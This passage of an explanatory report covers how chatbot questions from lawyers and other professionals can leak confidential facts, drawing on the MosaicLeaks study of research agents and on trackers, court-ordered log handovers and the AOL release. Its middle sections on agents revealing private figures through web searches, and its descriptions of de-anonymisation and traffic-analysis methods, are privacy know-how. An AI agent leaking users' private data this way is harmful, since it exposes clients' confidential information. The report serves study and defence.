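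A lawyer's questions are too few and too irregular for the theorem to apply directly, but an attacker can still use the same method of keeping only the possibilities that fit every answer. Suppose the lawyer disguises the number of affected products by writing "20,000 to 50,000" in one chat and "40,000 to 90,000" in another. If both ranges contain the true number, it is between 40,000 and 50,000. Repeating the first range would have revealed less.

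### An experiment with research agents

Many chatbots now search the web while they work, so one question from a user may set off a series of searches. When a research agent reads a company's private files and then searches the web for more information, its queries go to an outside search service. That service, in addition to the AI provider, receives fragments of what the agent is working on, in the order the agent needed them.

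*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such an observer can learn. It introduces 1,001 research tasks, of which 790 require both private company documents and public web pages. Each task is a chain of two to seven questions, and the answer to one is needed for another. In one example, the agent must first find how much the online traffic of the grocery company Lee's Market grew in 2020. The answer, 15%, is in a private document, but the agent searches the web for it twice. It then searches for something else that involves 15%. The observer can conclude that Lee's Market's online traffic grew by 15%, though no search stated this.

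A second language model played the observer. It saw the agent's web searches in order, but not the private documents, the agent's reasoning or its final answers. The researchers scored three levels of leakage:

1. *Intent leakage*: the observer can tell what questions the agent is researching.
2. *Answer leakage*: the observer can answer a question about the private documents when someone asks it.
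3. *Full-information leakage*: the observer can state a true private fact without any such prompt.

Answer leakage resembles what a litigant who knows what to look for could learn from a log, and full-information leakage resembles what a stranger reading it could learn. The researchers' main measure, privacy leakage, is the share of tasks in which the observer got at least one private fact wholly or partly right, with or without a prompt.

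They tested six open-weight models, each with and without an instruction warning that web searches could leak private information:

| Model | Intent leakage | Privacy leakage | Privacy leakage with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.2% | 42.9% | 34.8% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 53.8% | 39.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 51.1% | 34.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 33.4% | 27.2% |
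| Chroma Context-1 | 25.3% | 19.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 25.8% | 9.7% | 1.9% |

The instruction nearly eliminated leakage for Gemma, which already leaked the least and also solved the most tasks. It made no difference for StepFun and only a modest one for the rest. It mainly made the agents search less often, rather than word their searches more carefully.

#### Training an agent to be discreet

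The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, in two ways. Rewarding it only for doing the research well raised the share of tasks it solved completely from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised privacy leakage from 34.0% to 51.8%. The model had learned to search more, 7.4 times per task instead of 3.8, and each search gave the observer more information.

In the other version, the researchers also penalized searches that leaked. A separate model estimated the probability P that a set of searches would reveal something private, and the agent paid the larger of two penalties for each new batch of searches *w*:

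direct penalty = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic penalty = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

Here *W* is the new batch together with the recent searches before it. Suppose the new batch has a 40% chance of leaking by itself and the earlier searches have a 45% chance, but together they have an 80% chance. The direct penalty is zero and the mosaic penalty is 0.3, so the agent is penalized for what the new batch reveals when combined with the earlier searches.

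With both penalties, privacy leakage fell to 6.5%, and the model still solved 58.1% of the tasks. With the direct penalty alone, the model learned to judge each batch separately, and leakage was 15.1%, more than twice as high. This is the study's clearest evidence for choosing auditing over memoryless checks.

The trained model became more discreet by wording its searches differently, even though it made more of them (5.1 per task, against the original model's 3.8). The share of its searches that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. In one task, the original model searched for a named company's drop in unauthorized access attempts, while the trained model searched for how password policies affect such attempts in healthcare systems generally. However, another of the trained model's searches in that task still named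 the company, and the observer got a private fact partly right.

A filter that deleted every name, number or date it recognized also cut the original model's leakage, from 34.0% to 3.8%, but the model then solved fewer tasks (42.5%). Masking helped much less in Wen and Li's interviews, probably because the names were already gone.

#### How far to trust the figures

The observer was not an especially strong model. When Gurung and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 instead on 100 of the test tasks, privacy leakage rose from 38.3% to 52.0% for the original model and from 7.3% to 14.3% for the discreet one. Intent leakage rose much further. Opus identified what the original model was researching in 96.3% of tasks, and did the same for the discreet model in 75.7%.

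Some of that increase may come from the grading, because Opus also graded the guesses and did so more generously than the first grader. The two graders agreed only moderately on intent. Still, an agent can leave a company's name and figures out of a search much more easily than it can hide what the search is about.

Other features of the experiment raise the rates. The documents are synthetic and describe only three invented companies. The researchers discarded many candidate questions that an agent could research without including a private value in a search, so the tasks are much more likely to cause leaks than ordinary work. The observer saw every search for one task, in order and separate from anyone else's, whereas a real search service may have to pick one lawyer's searches out of a firm's traffic.

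The effects of training seem more general than the specific leakage rates. In two other small models, task training also raised leakage and the privacy penalty lowered it again. One of them, Gemma-3-4B-IT, leaked almost nothing before training, but only because it hardly ever searched.

The observer in *MosaicLeaks* is a search service. A company that runs a hosted model can read confidential figures directly, because it receives the question, the uploaded documents and the agent's intermediate work. If a lawyer pastes the device maker's inspection report into a hosted agent, these percentages describe only the additional leak to the search company. They matter most to someone who runs a model on their own computer for privacy but lets it search the web.

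An observer who can't read an agent's searches can still learn about the user from the sites it visits. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines what an internet provider or an office firewall could infer from the addresses of those sites and the timing of the visits. An agent may open 70 to 140 sites for one question, far more than a person would. The researchers trained a model on pairs of questions and site lists, then used it to guess questions from new lists. By their own measure of similarity, the guesses recovered more than 73% of what the questions asked for and the subject knowledge in them. From several sessions, the attack inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits of the user.

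The observer may still not be able to recover the exact wording or the one fact that matters. The users were partly synthetic, and the attack assumes no VPN and no encryption of the site names. Jeong and colleagues describe companies exposing merger plans in this way, but they did not test that scenario.

### What a company's searches say about its plans

The subject of a business's research can be as sensitive as any fact in its files. If a device maker asks whether a rival's patent on a pump valve is valid, when it expires and which designs avoid it, the company is probably planning a similar valve or expecting a lawsuit. A drug company's questions about one molecule and one disease suggest an unannounced trial. A doctor who asks how two drugs interact probably has a patient taking both.

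The order of the questions can show how close a plan is to happening. If the lawyer asks about supplier misconduct one week, barring directors from trading shares the next, and the wording of an announcement the third, an investor who sees all three questions would expect bad news soon, even without knowing the details.

Finance researchers have measured some of this for takeovers and share stakes. Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020), in *Information flows among rivals and corporate investment*, tracked how often companies obtained their rivals' public disclosures. The flow of information between two companies predicted later mergers and acquisitions, as well as how, and how much, companies invested relative to their rivals. This is a tendency across many pairs of companies, which also read their rivals' reports for routine reasons, so one download is weak evidence of a particular deal.

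The study of activist investors in *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner*, described earlier, could link particular investors to particular plans because it relied on repetition. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors* (2020), its authors examined searches in the ten days before each activist's announcement. One download in that window may be chance, but a run of them, each for the same activist's next target, very probably is not. The log of who had searched was itself a public record, as Whyte (2020) reported in *Investors Seem to Know About Activist Campaigns Before They Happen. Should They?*

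#### The Bloomberg complaints

The closest documented case of a service's staff drawing conclusions from customers' activity is the 2013 dispute over Bloomberg's terminals. CJR's *Audit Notes* (2013), relaying the New York Post, reported that besides the log-in times described earlier, staff could see how many times a customer had used a particular function. Bloomberg's chief executive said reporters could not see which news stories clients had read or which securities they had looked at, according to Carrier Management. A reporter could therefore have noticed that a trader had suddenly started using the bond tools, but could not have seen which bonds the trader was looking at.

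The law firm Hogan Lovells and the compliance consultancy Promontory then carried out an outside review, which covered more than half a million Bloomberg stories, 425 staff interviews and 230,000 tests of the client data systems (Finextra, *Bloomberg vows to increase oversight in wake of client data privacy probe*). According to the Wall Street Journal's account, cited in *Review chronicles Bloomberg's missteps* (Roush, 2013), the review found no evidence of widespread abuse. A number of journalists had used subscriber data in their reporting, for example to look up contact details, but the review identified only two occasions of greater concern.

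The case is good evidence that people with access to usage data sometimes draw conclusions from it, but not that they often do. The reporters saw counts and log-in times, which is much less information than a chatbot's provider holds, because the provider stores the questions themselves.

Newsday's *Bloomberg News reporters curbed on client data* reports that the review traced the reporters' access to a "long-standing policy". Bloomberg had not been hacked, and the reporters had not evaded any controls. According to the Wall Street Journal, people inside the company had raised concerns about the access two years before the complaints, but internal misunderstandings left it in place.

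## Who can obtain stored conversations

A company that runs a hosted model may keep its customers' questions for years, and other people can end up with copies.

### What happens to a question

When the device maker's lawyer submits the question, other companies' software may be running on the web page. The question is encrypted on its way to the provider, which has to decrypt it because ordinary models can't work on encrypted text. The provider's software may screen it for prohibited uses before the model writes an answer. The provider then usually stores the question and answer, and in a consumer account they appear in the user's chat history.

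OpenAI (2025) told a federal court in December that it compresses conversations for long-term storage and moves them offline, where only a few facts about each one, such as its date, can still be searched. It said that finding every conversation that mentions a particular newspaper would require decompressing and processing billions of them. If so, an employee cannot find conversations in that storage by searching for a phrase such as "falsified sterilization records." The conversations in one lawyer's account are much easier to read, because ChatGPT shows users their own history.

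ChatGPT keeps ordinary conversations until the user deletes them. The 30-day period mentioned earlier applies to deleted and temporary chats, and a court can extend it. In 2025 a court made OpenAI preserve conversations that users had deleted, over the company's privacy objections, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025). While the order was in force, OpenAI still had a copy of any careless thread a lawyer deleted. OpenAI says it has since restored users' control over their chats.

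Less is publicly known about who reads the conversations. OpenAI told the court that it always de-identifies customers' conversations before analyzing their content. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action alleging that workers at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

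OpenAI's defense in another privacy suit matters more for professionals. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that the company argued the plaintiff had agreed to terms that "expressly inform users" it may disclose their prompts to third parties. In its 1998 opinion, the bar association had in mind a colleague who would keep a matter confidential without being asked. A lawyer with a consumer account would find it hard to claim that they expected the same of a company that takes this position in court.

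### Twenty million conversations

The largest known handover of chatbot conversations came from a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers say OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduces them. To measure how often it does, they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion stored conversations in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

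The two sides then disagreed about what OpenAI had offered. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, while the publishers wanted the whole sample. The publishers themselves estimated that such conversations make up 0.001% to 0.006% of all conversations, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all of it. OpenAI's main defense is *fair use*, a doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission, and the company relies partly on the fact that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news. Wang therefore found that conversations about other subjects were relevant too. She considered users' privacy interests sincere but sufficiently protected by three safeguards:

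- The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI keeps.
- OpenAI would de-identify it.
- A protective order limits what the parties can do with evidence. Only the publishers' lawyers and expert analysts would see the conversations.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case in which an appeals court blocked the release of thousands of wiretapped conversations. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, Stein found that case different because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily, while the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal. He also found no legal authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method.

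Judge Stein asked only whether another judge's decision was "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A different judge could therefore lawfully order a company to hand over less. In a 2021 case that OpenAI cited, a judge in the same district let plaintiffs see customer chats with the weight-loss company Noom only if the chats matched search terms.

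#### What de-identification leaves

OpenAI's strongest argument, which applies directly to hypotheticals, was that its process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers but was never designed to remove private facts that don't identify anyone. Its examples included trading strategies, medical details and confidential source code.

A professional who writes a careful hypothetical has already removed everything that de-identification looks for. The device maker's question would pass through unchanged, including the statement that the plant falsified records. De-identification would still help by separating the question from the lawyer's account. A reader would then have the same chance of picking the right company as the stranger in the earlier example, which was 5% without the detail about the finance chief and 63% with it.

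Privacy lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Government thought re-identification very unlikely here. Ryan Kriger, who used to work on privacy at the US Federal Trade Commission, could not imagine the publishers' lawyers attempting it. Those lawyers have no reason to look for a medical-device company, and the protective order bars them from disclosing the data without permission or using it commercially. Trying every conversation would also cost between $20 million and $80 million, at the $1 to $4 per attempt that Lermen and colleagues paid for their agent. But someone interested in a single industry could avoid most of that cost by searching the text for "sterilization" and trying only the results.

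The chance that a particular question was in the sample is also small. If OpenAI sampled evenly from 20 billion conversations, each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, and a lawyer with 100 stored conversations had about a 10% chance that at least one was included. The law firm Anderson Kill reports that the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise chats.

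An opponent in a lawsuit can also request conversations directly from the user's employer. OpenAI asked the Times for logs from the newspaper's internal tool, which was built on OpenAI's models. The Times claimed the privilege that protects reporters' work, and the court refused OpenAI's request. OpenAI complained that the court had protected the Times's private but non-identifying information while exposing the same kind of information from OpenAI's users.

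#### Since the ruling

OpenAI complied with the order. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant. The redaction may have gone further than OpenAI's brief suggested. A Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), relays an allegation that the sample arrived with so many deletions that the court called it unusable. If that is right, some hypotheticals may have lost identifying details after all, but the publishers could not use the sample for the purpose they wanted it for.

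In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as anonymous and recently discovered. They date from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The parties were to discuss privacy protections in a confidential settlement conference.

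In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, which they accuse of hiding evidence. Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quotes their lawyer as saying that the company had misrepresented its ability to search its logs for two years. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade its users' privacy. The publishers base their claim on an OpenAI engineer's testimony. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) reproduces an excerpt, part of which remains secret. Сизов reports that the publishers allege OpenAI had built an internal database of about 78 million anonymized conversations before the Times sued.

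If the publishers are right, conversations are easier to search than OpenAI told the court, and clients can't count on their old questions being hard to find. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November the wider case was still awaiting a ruling on whether it needs a trial.

### Privilege

Someone who obtains a conversation may be unable to use it in court. In the United States, *attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. The *work-product doctrine* protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation. Two federal courts applied these rules to AI chatbots in February 2026 and reached different results.

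In the first case, Bradley Heppner learned from a grand jury subpoena that he was under investigation, and then asked the public version of Claude several questions. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* reports that federal agents found the exchanges on devices they seized when they arrested him. His lawyers conceded that they had not asked him to use Claude. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither doctrine protected the exchanges. According to Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026), he ruled this way because Heppner had disclosed the information to a third party who was not a lawyer.

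In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court protected a self-represented plaintiff's AI-assisted preparation. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* quotes the court's reasoning that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so typing into one discloses nothing to an adversary.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Sharing a communication with almost any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, but work product generally loses its protection only when it reaches an opponent or is likely to. Warner was preparing her own case, whereas Heppner's lawyers had not directed his research. A Texas court later protected a party's use of ChatGPT in a commercial dispute, according to *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* (גיל, 2026) in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

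None of these people was a lawyer asking about a client. The device maker's lawyer would have a better argument than Heppner, because the question would be the lawyer's own work. Security Boulevard notes that a lawyer's search history can also reveal strategy, yet courts did not treat searches on the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis as waiving privilege. Work-product protection applies only when litigation is expected, however, and a question about when to tell the market might be part of ordinary compliance advice.

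Some judges try to prevent disclosure. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, the court barred the parties from putting evidence from the case into "open-loop" AI tools, out of concern that the tools could expose it permanently (Smith 2026, *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*). Smith writes for Everlaw, which sells AI tools to lawyers.

Privilege controls what a court will admit as evidence or force a party to produce, but it doesn't stop someone who has read a conversation from acting on it. An investor who learns of the falsified records from a user's question can sell the company's shares whether or not a judge would admit the question.

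### Scripts on the page

Other companies can also receive a conversation while the lawyer is still typing. Websites commonly run *trackers*, small programs from advertising and analytics companies that report what visitors do. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) checked whether AI chat sites run them too. In May 2026 they opened accounts on 42 services, asked every service in a group the same questions, and recorded what the browser sent and to whom.

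| What the service sent to trackers | 25 general chatbots | 17 for education, health or law |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation's title | 13 | 8 |
| The user's exact question | 4 | 5 |
| The user's email address, along with the title or question | 11 | 8 |
| Both the conversation and the email address, to the same company | 8 | 7 |

In all, 21 services sent trackers conversation titles and nine sent exact questions. The titles leaked by accident. A chatbot gives each conversation a short title that summarizes it and puts that title where an ordinary site puts an article's headline, so trackers that routinely record which article a visitor is reading collect the title instead.

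When a conversation is framed as a hypothetical, its title can be the most damaging part to expose. A chatbot might title the device maker's conversation "Disclosing a supplier's falsified records", which leaves out the industry, the company's size and the finance chief but includes the confidential fact. The email address identifies the law firm, and a reader who also has the firm's client list may have only a few companies to choose from.

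Some services hash the email address, which hides little from a company like Google or Meta that already holds many people's addresses. Six of the eight general chatbots that sent both items to one company also sent something that linked them, such as a shared tracking cookie. For the other two, the company would have had to link the items by network address or similar clues.

Professionals use some of the services that leaked the most. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent Meta and ByteDance the conversation's title and the user's email address in the same request. SciSpace and Elicit, which help researchers work with scientific papers, sent conversation titles and email addresses to outside companies, and SciSpace also sent users' questions. A scientist's question can reveal an unpublished idea.

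Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie, kept the default settings and used free accounts open to anyone. They did not test the enterprise services that many law firms and hospitals buy. They ran only one session for each setup, so the counts for a particular site may be inaccurate. When they first measured ChatGPT, it sent titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, but the trackers were gone before their later tests. Sites can therefore add or remove trackers within weeks.

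An earlier study, *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found leaks of exact questions on fewer services. The researchers tested 20 chatbots with a sensitive question, "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen contacted outside companies, and three exposed the question's text through *session replay*, software that records a visit so the site's owner can watch it later. The researchers saw no leaks of content or identity in private mode. Google's Gemini contacted no outside companies, but the study did not count a service's owner as an outside company, and Google received the most tracker traffic in the later study.

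#### Links that open the conversation

Researchers at IMDEA Networks, a Spanish institute, found that some services sent trackers the conversation's web address. According to their project page, LeakyLM, addresses from Grok and Perplexity often worked for anyone who had them, so a tracker that received one could have opened the conversation. Sharing a Grok conversation also created a public image of its text. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* reports that trackers also received identifiers that could connect the chats to people.

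The researchers acknowledged that they had no evidence yet of trackers reading conversations. In *LeakyLM*, the critic ndurner cited this in arguing that the report was framed too dramatically. The study also covered ChatGPT and Claude, but by ndurner's reading only Grok and some Perplexity setups leaked an address that could have opened a conversation, and Perplexity seems to have removed one of the trackers in April 2026.

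A web address that anyone can open is a lasting risk because it may reach people who are more likely than an advertising system to read the page, though the critic is right that receiving an address is different from using it. If a search engine indexes the page, anyone who searches for falsified sterilization records could read the lawyer's question.

Browser assistants, AI tools that work alongside the open page, can reveal names that the user never typed. *Big Help or Big Brother?* examined nine of them and found that they often sent the page's full content to their own servers, sometimes including what the user had entered in forms. Some also passed prompts to trackers such as Google Analytics. If a doctor asks a question without naming the patient while the patient's record is open in the browser, an assistant that reads the record could send the name with the question.

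### Thieves, buyers and eavesdroppers

A thief can obtain conversations without breaking into the provider's systems. Bekos and colleagues cite a report of malicious browser extensions that copied users' conversations from ten AI platforms. Such an extension can read whatever the user can see on the page, so neither encryption nor the provider's retention rules would stop it. It can also collect the rest of the lawyer's history, which makes the mosaic problem worse.

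A provider can also fail and sell its assets, including stored conversations. Futurism (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, had announced its bankruptcy that October. In December the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had won the auction for its platform, subject to court approval. The sale includes users' data, except that of users under 18. A legal research start-up that failed could pass on its stored questions in the same way. The risk to a client may change even if no stranger sees the text, because the new owner may have information that the old one lacked. For example, an insurer that bought a medical chatbot could compare users' questions with its own claims records.

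Someone who can watch a law firm's internet connection can learn something about its chatbot conversations without decrypting them, because the size and timing of each packet remain visible. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so packet sizes can reflect the lengths of the words. An eavesdropper can train software to recognize the patterns that answers about a chosen subject produce, then watch for similar ones. Padding the pieces to hide their sizes makes this harder.

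This method is better for checking whether someone asked about a suspected subject, such as takeovers, than for learning what they asked. Jeong and colleagues' attack on research agents, described earlier, relied on similar clues. If a lawyer has only one client, the subject alone may be enough to show that an inquiry exists.

### Would anyone at the provider look?

The Bloomberg cases remain the clearest documented example of a service's employees drawing conclusions from what customers did. Reported cases at AI companies would be a poor measure of how often this happens, because an inference leaves little trace. A reviewer assigned to read flagged conversations breaks no rule by reading the device maker's question, and may recognize the company without looking anything up. If the company's shares fell before its announcement, it would probably suspect its own staff, its bankers or the plant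 long before it considered the chatbot. Even the provider could tell only that the reviewer had opened the conversation.

An outside audit like Bloomberg's gives better evidence, because the auditors can test who has access and interview the people who have it. Customers of an AI provider usually cannot do this, so they have to judge the provider by its incentives and contracts. A provider with many business customers has a lot to lose from a single scandal, though a contractor who reads conversations for hourly pay may have less to lose.

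### Keeping the text out of reach

Professionals can limit who receives the text, but each method still requires them to trust someone. The anonymizing proxy discussed earlier hides only the asker's identity. The methods below protect the content of the question.

| Method | Who must still be trusted | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | The provider, and any company whose software passes on the question | A special contract, and features that need stored chats |
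| Protected hardware | The chipmaker, and whoever wrote and checked the software | A smaller choice of models and providers |
| Encrypted computation | The asker's own device and the encryption | Too much processing for everyday use |
| Model on the asker's own machines | The asker's own staff, computers and downloaded software | Equipment and upkeep, and no access to the best closed models |

Under a *zero-retention* contract, the provider discards each question after answering it, so a later hacker, buyer or litigant cannot get it from the provider. The customer still relies on the provider's promise, because the provider handles the text in readable form. A court could also, in principle, order the provider to keep text it would normally discard, as happened with deleted chats. The contract binds only the provider, so if the lawyer uses a legal research tool that sends questions to the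 provider, the toolmaker may keep its own copy.

*Protected hardware* runs the model inside a sealed part of a processor that the operator of the machine cannot read. The processor can send the customer a signed statement of which software is running, which the customer can check before sending anything. The provider's staff can't read the question even while the model is answering it. The protection fails if the chip has a flaw or the approved software keeps a copy of the question.

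With *encrypted computation*, the provider never has anything readable. The asker encrypts the question and keeps the key, the provider's computers compute on the encrypted data, and only the asker can decrypt the result. The heavy processing this requires limits it for now to small models and special tasks.

If a firm runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI provider is involved, but the saved conversations carry some of the same risks as any other file. Heppner's exchanges with Claude came from his own devices, and a search under warrant would have turned up a local model's history there just as easily. If the local model can search the web, the search service receives its queries, and such queries gave away private facts in the *MosaicLeaks* experiment.

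The first three methods may not stop a tracker or a malicious extension, because these read the page in the lawyer's browser before anything is encrypted or discarded. An eavesdropper may still see that the firm sends long questions late at night in the week before its client reports results. To protect against trackers and malicious extensions, a firm would need software without trackers and computers where staff can't install extensions, as well as a suitable contract.

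For most professionals the realistic choice is between a consumer account and a business account with short or zero retention. Moving to the business account is much cheaper than using protected hardware or a local model, and it prevents the kinds of disclosure that have exposed the most text, since the publishers' sample contained no Enterprise chats. The lawyer's name is still attached to the question while the provider processes it, so the wording still matters if anyone there reads it.

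## Releasing query logs and statistics about them

OpenAI gave 20 million conversations to a small group of lawyers and experts under a court's protective order. In the summer of 2006, the internet company AOL posted about 20 million searches on a public website because a team there hoped academics would study them. The file covered three months of searches by some 657,000 Americans. AOL had replaced each person's name with a number that stayed the same across all of that person's searches.

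Within days, reporters had found one of the searchers. *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people with the last name Arnold, and for homes sold in one subdivision of Gwinnett County. Together these led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who recognized the searches when a reporter read some of them to her. No single search would have been enough to identify her, but the reporters could combine them because all were listed under the same number.

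AOL took the file down and apologized, but copies kept circulating. AOL's chief technology officer resigned, the company fired two employees, and users brought a class action (Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues, *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately*, 2009).

Arnold had also searched for hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, and a stranger could easily have concluded that she was ill. But she often looked up her friends' medical problems for them, which makes her a rough counterpart of the professional asker. Identifying her did not reveal whose illnesses they were, though someone who knew her friends might have guessed. An AOL spokesman knew of no other searcher who had been identified, but several bloggers claimed to have identified some.

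Dropping the numbers would have helped only partly. Korolova and colleagues point out that someone could use the timing of searches to reconstruct one person's session, and that a single search can be damaging if it contains something such as a credit card number. A question to a chatbot is worse in this respect, since the device maker's lawyer put four identifying details into one message.

### Replacing words with codes

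Another idea was to replace each word with a code, using the same code wherever the word occurs, so that researchers can still see which searches share words. In *On Anonymizing Query Logs via Token-based Hashing*, Kumar, Novak and colleagues (2007) tested this on logs from Yahoo, where they worked, and found that an attacker could recover most of the common words.

The attacker needs a second log in plain text, such as the AOL file. The attacker identifies a code by the other codes that appear beside it, because too many words are about equally common to tell apart by frequency alone. So many people search for "Tom Cruise" and "Jane Fonda" that an attacker can work out the codes for "Tom" and "Jane", which then help to decode the last names of less famous Toms and Janes. The researchers' software started with a rough guess for every code and improved the guesses in rounds, since each correct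 match provides evidence about the codes beside it.

Among words that occurred in both logs, the attack decoded 99% of the 1,000 most common and 68% of the 16,000 most common. Many of its mistakes were related words, such as "fireplace" for "furnace" or "Hertz" for "Avis", so a reader could still tell what the search was about. Unusual names and strings of digits mostly stayed hidden because they appear too rarely to have a pattern.

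The codes would do little to protect a hypothetical question. The device maker's question has no names or account numbers for them to hide, and nearly all its words are ordinary ones like "plant", "records" and "finance chief". Each word also appears alongside 36 others, compared with two or three in a typical search, so the question would probably be easier to decode than anything in the Yahoo logs.

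### A threshold with noise

Korolova and colleagues gave up on publishing the whole log. They looked for a method that would release only some of the queries and come with a proof about what the release could reveal. The proof uses *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what is published. Take two logs, D₁ and D₂, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's searches. A publishing method A satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

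Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D₁ and D₂ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that break the limit.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain lawyer's question is in the log. If e^ε is 10, the value Korolova and colleagues used, and we ignore δ, nothing in the release can raise that belief above about 9%. If ε is 0.04, the limit is 1.04%. The limit holds whatever the reader already knows, a large advantage over k, which drops from 20 to 1 when a reader learns one more fact.

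Their method keeps only a fixed number of queries from each person. It then counts how often people asked each query, adds random noise to the count, and publishes the query if the noisy count passes a threshold. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is centered on zero and usually gives small numbers. With a threshold of 100 and noise of scale 10, the method publishes a query that people asked c times with probability ½ × e^(−(100 − c)/10) if c is below 100, and with probability 1 − ½ × e^(−(c − 100)/10) if c is above 100.

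| Times people asked the query | Chance that the method publishes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025% |
| 80 | 6.8% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 120 | 93% |
| 150 | 99.7% |

The noise makes it hard for an attacker to learn whether anyone else asked a particular question. If the publisher released every query that more than 100 people had asked, an attacker could submit a suspected question from 100 accounts. If the question then appeared in the release, somebody else must have asked it too. With the noise, the question has a 50% chance of publication if only the attacker's accounts asked it and a 55% chance if one other person also did, so the result reveals very little.

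A professional's hypothetical is nearly always a query that one person asked once. The device maker's question would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of being published. That risk is very low for one client, but if a million people each asked one unique question, the method would publish about 25 of them. Korolova and colleagues therefore advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of users. Raising the threshold to 200 cuts the expected number of published unique questions from 25 to about 0.001.

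The method is of little use for studying unusual queries. It could publish at most about 0.75% of the distinct queries in a week of a major search engine's logs from October 2007. These were so popular that they made up between 10% and 35% of all searches. A researcher could learn a lot from them about spelling mistakes or famous people, but nothing about what lawyers ask.

### Publishing whole conversations

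Counting identical questions doesn't work for chatbots, because people rarely word a long question the same way. Some researchers have instead published whole conversations with the names removed. The best known collection is WildChat, which contains a million conversations from people who were given free access to OpenAI's models.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) prints some of the collection's medical chats. One describes a girl aged six years and four months with early breast development, a bone age of eight and a list of test results. Another begins with what looks like a child's first name, although software had removed the names it recognized. Either could be a textbook exercise. If they describe real children, a parent would recognize their child within seconds. Some sensitive chats have since been removed from the collection, but this does not affect copies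 that people had already downloaded.

WildChat resembles AOL's release in that a reader can often tell which conversations came from the same user, as Pham and colleagues did. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes WildChat as skewed toward casual and creative use, so professionals are probably rarer in it than among a provider's paying customers. Anthropic also released the full text of its interviews with scientists, some of whom researchers later identified.

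### Publishing summaries

Providers can describe what people use chatbots for without publishing any conversation. In 2024 Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, presented the system that Anthropic uses, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
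2. Software turns the answers into embeddings and groups the similar ones.
3. The system drops every group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
5. Another model grades the descriptions for privacy, and the system deletes any that fail.

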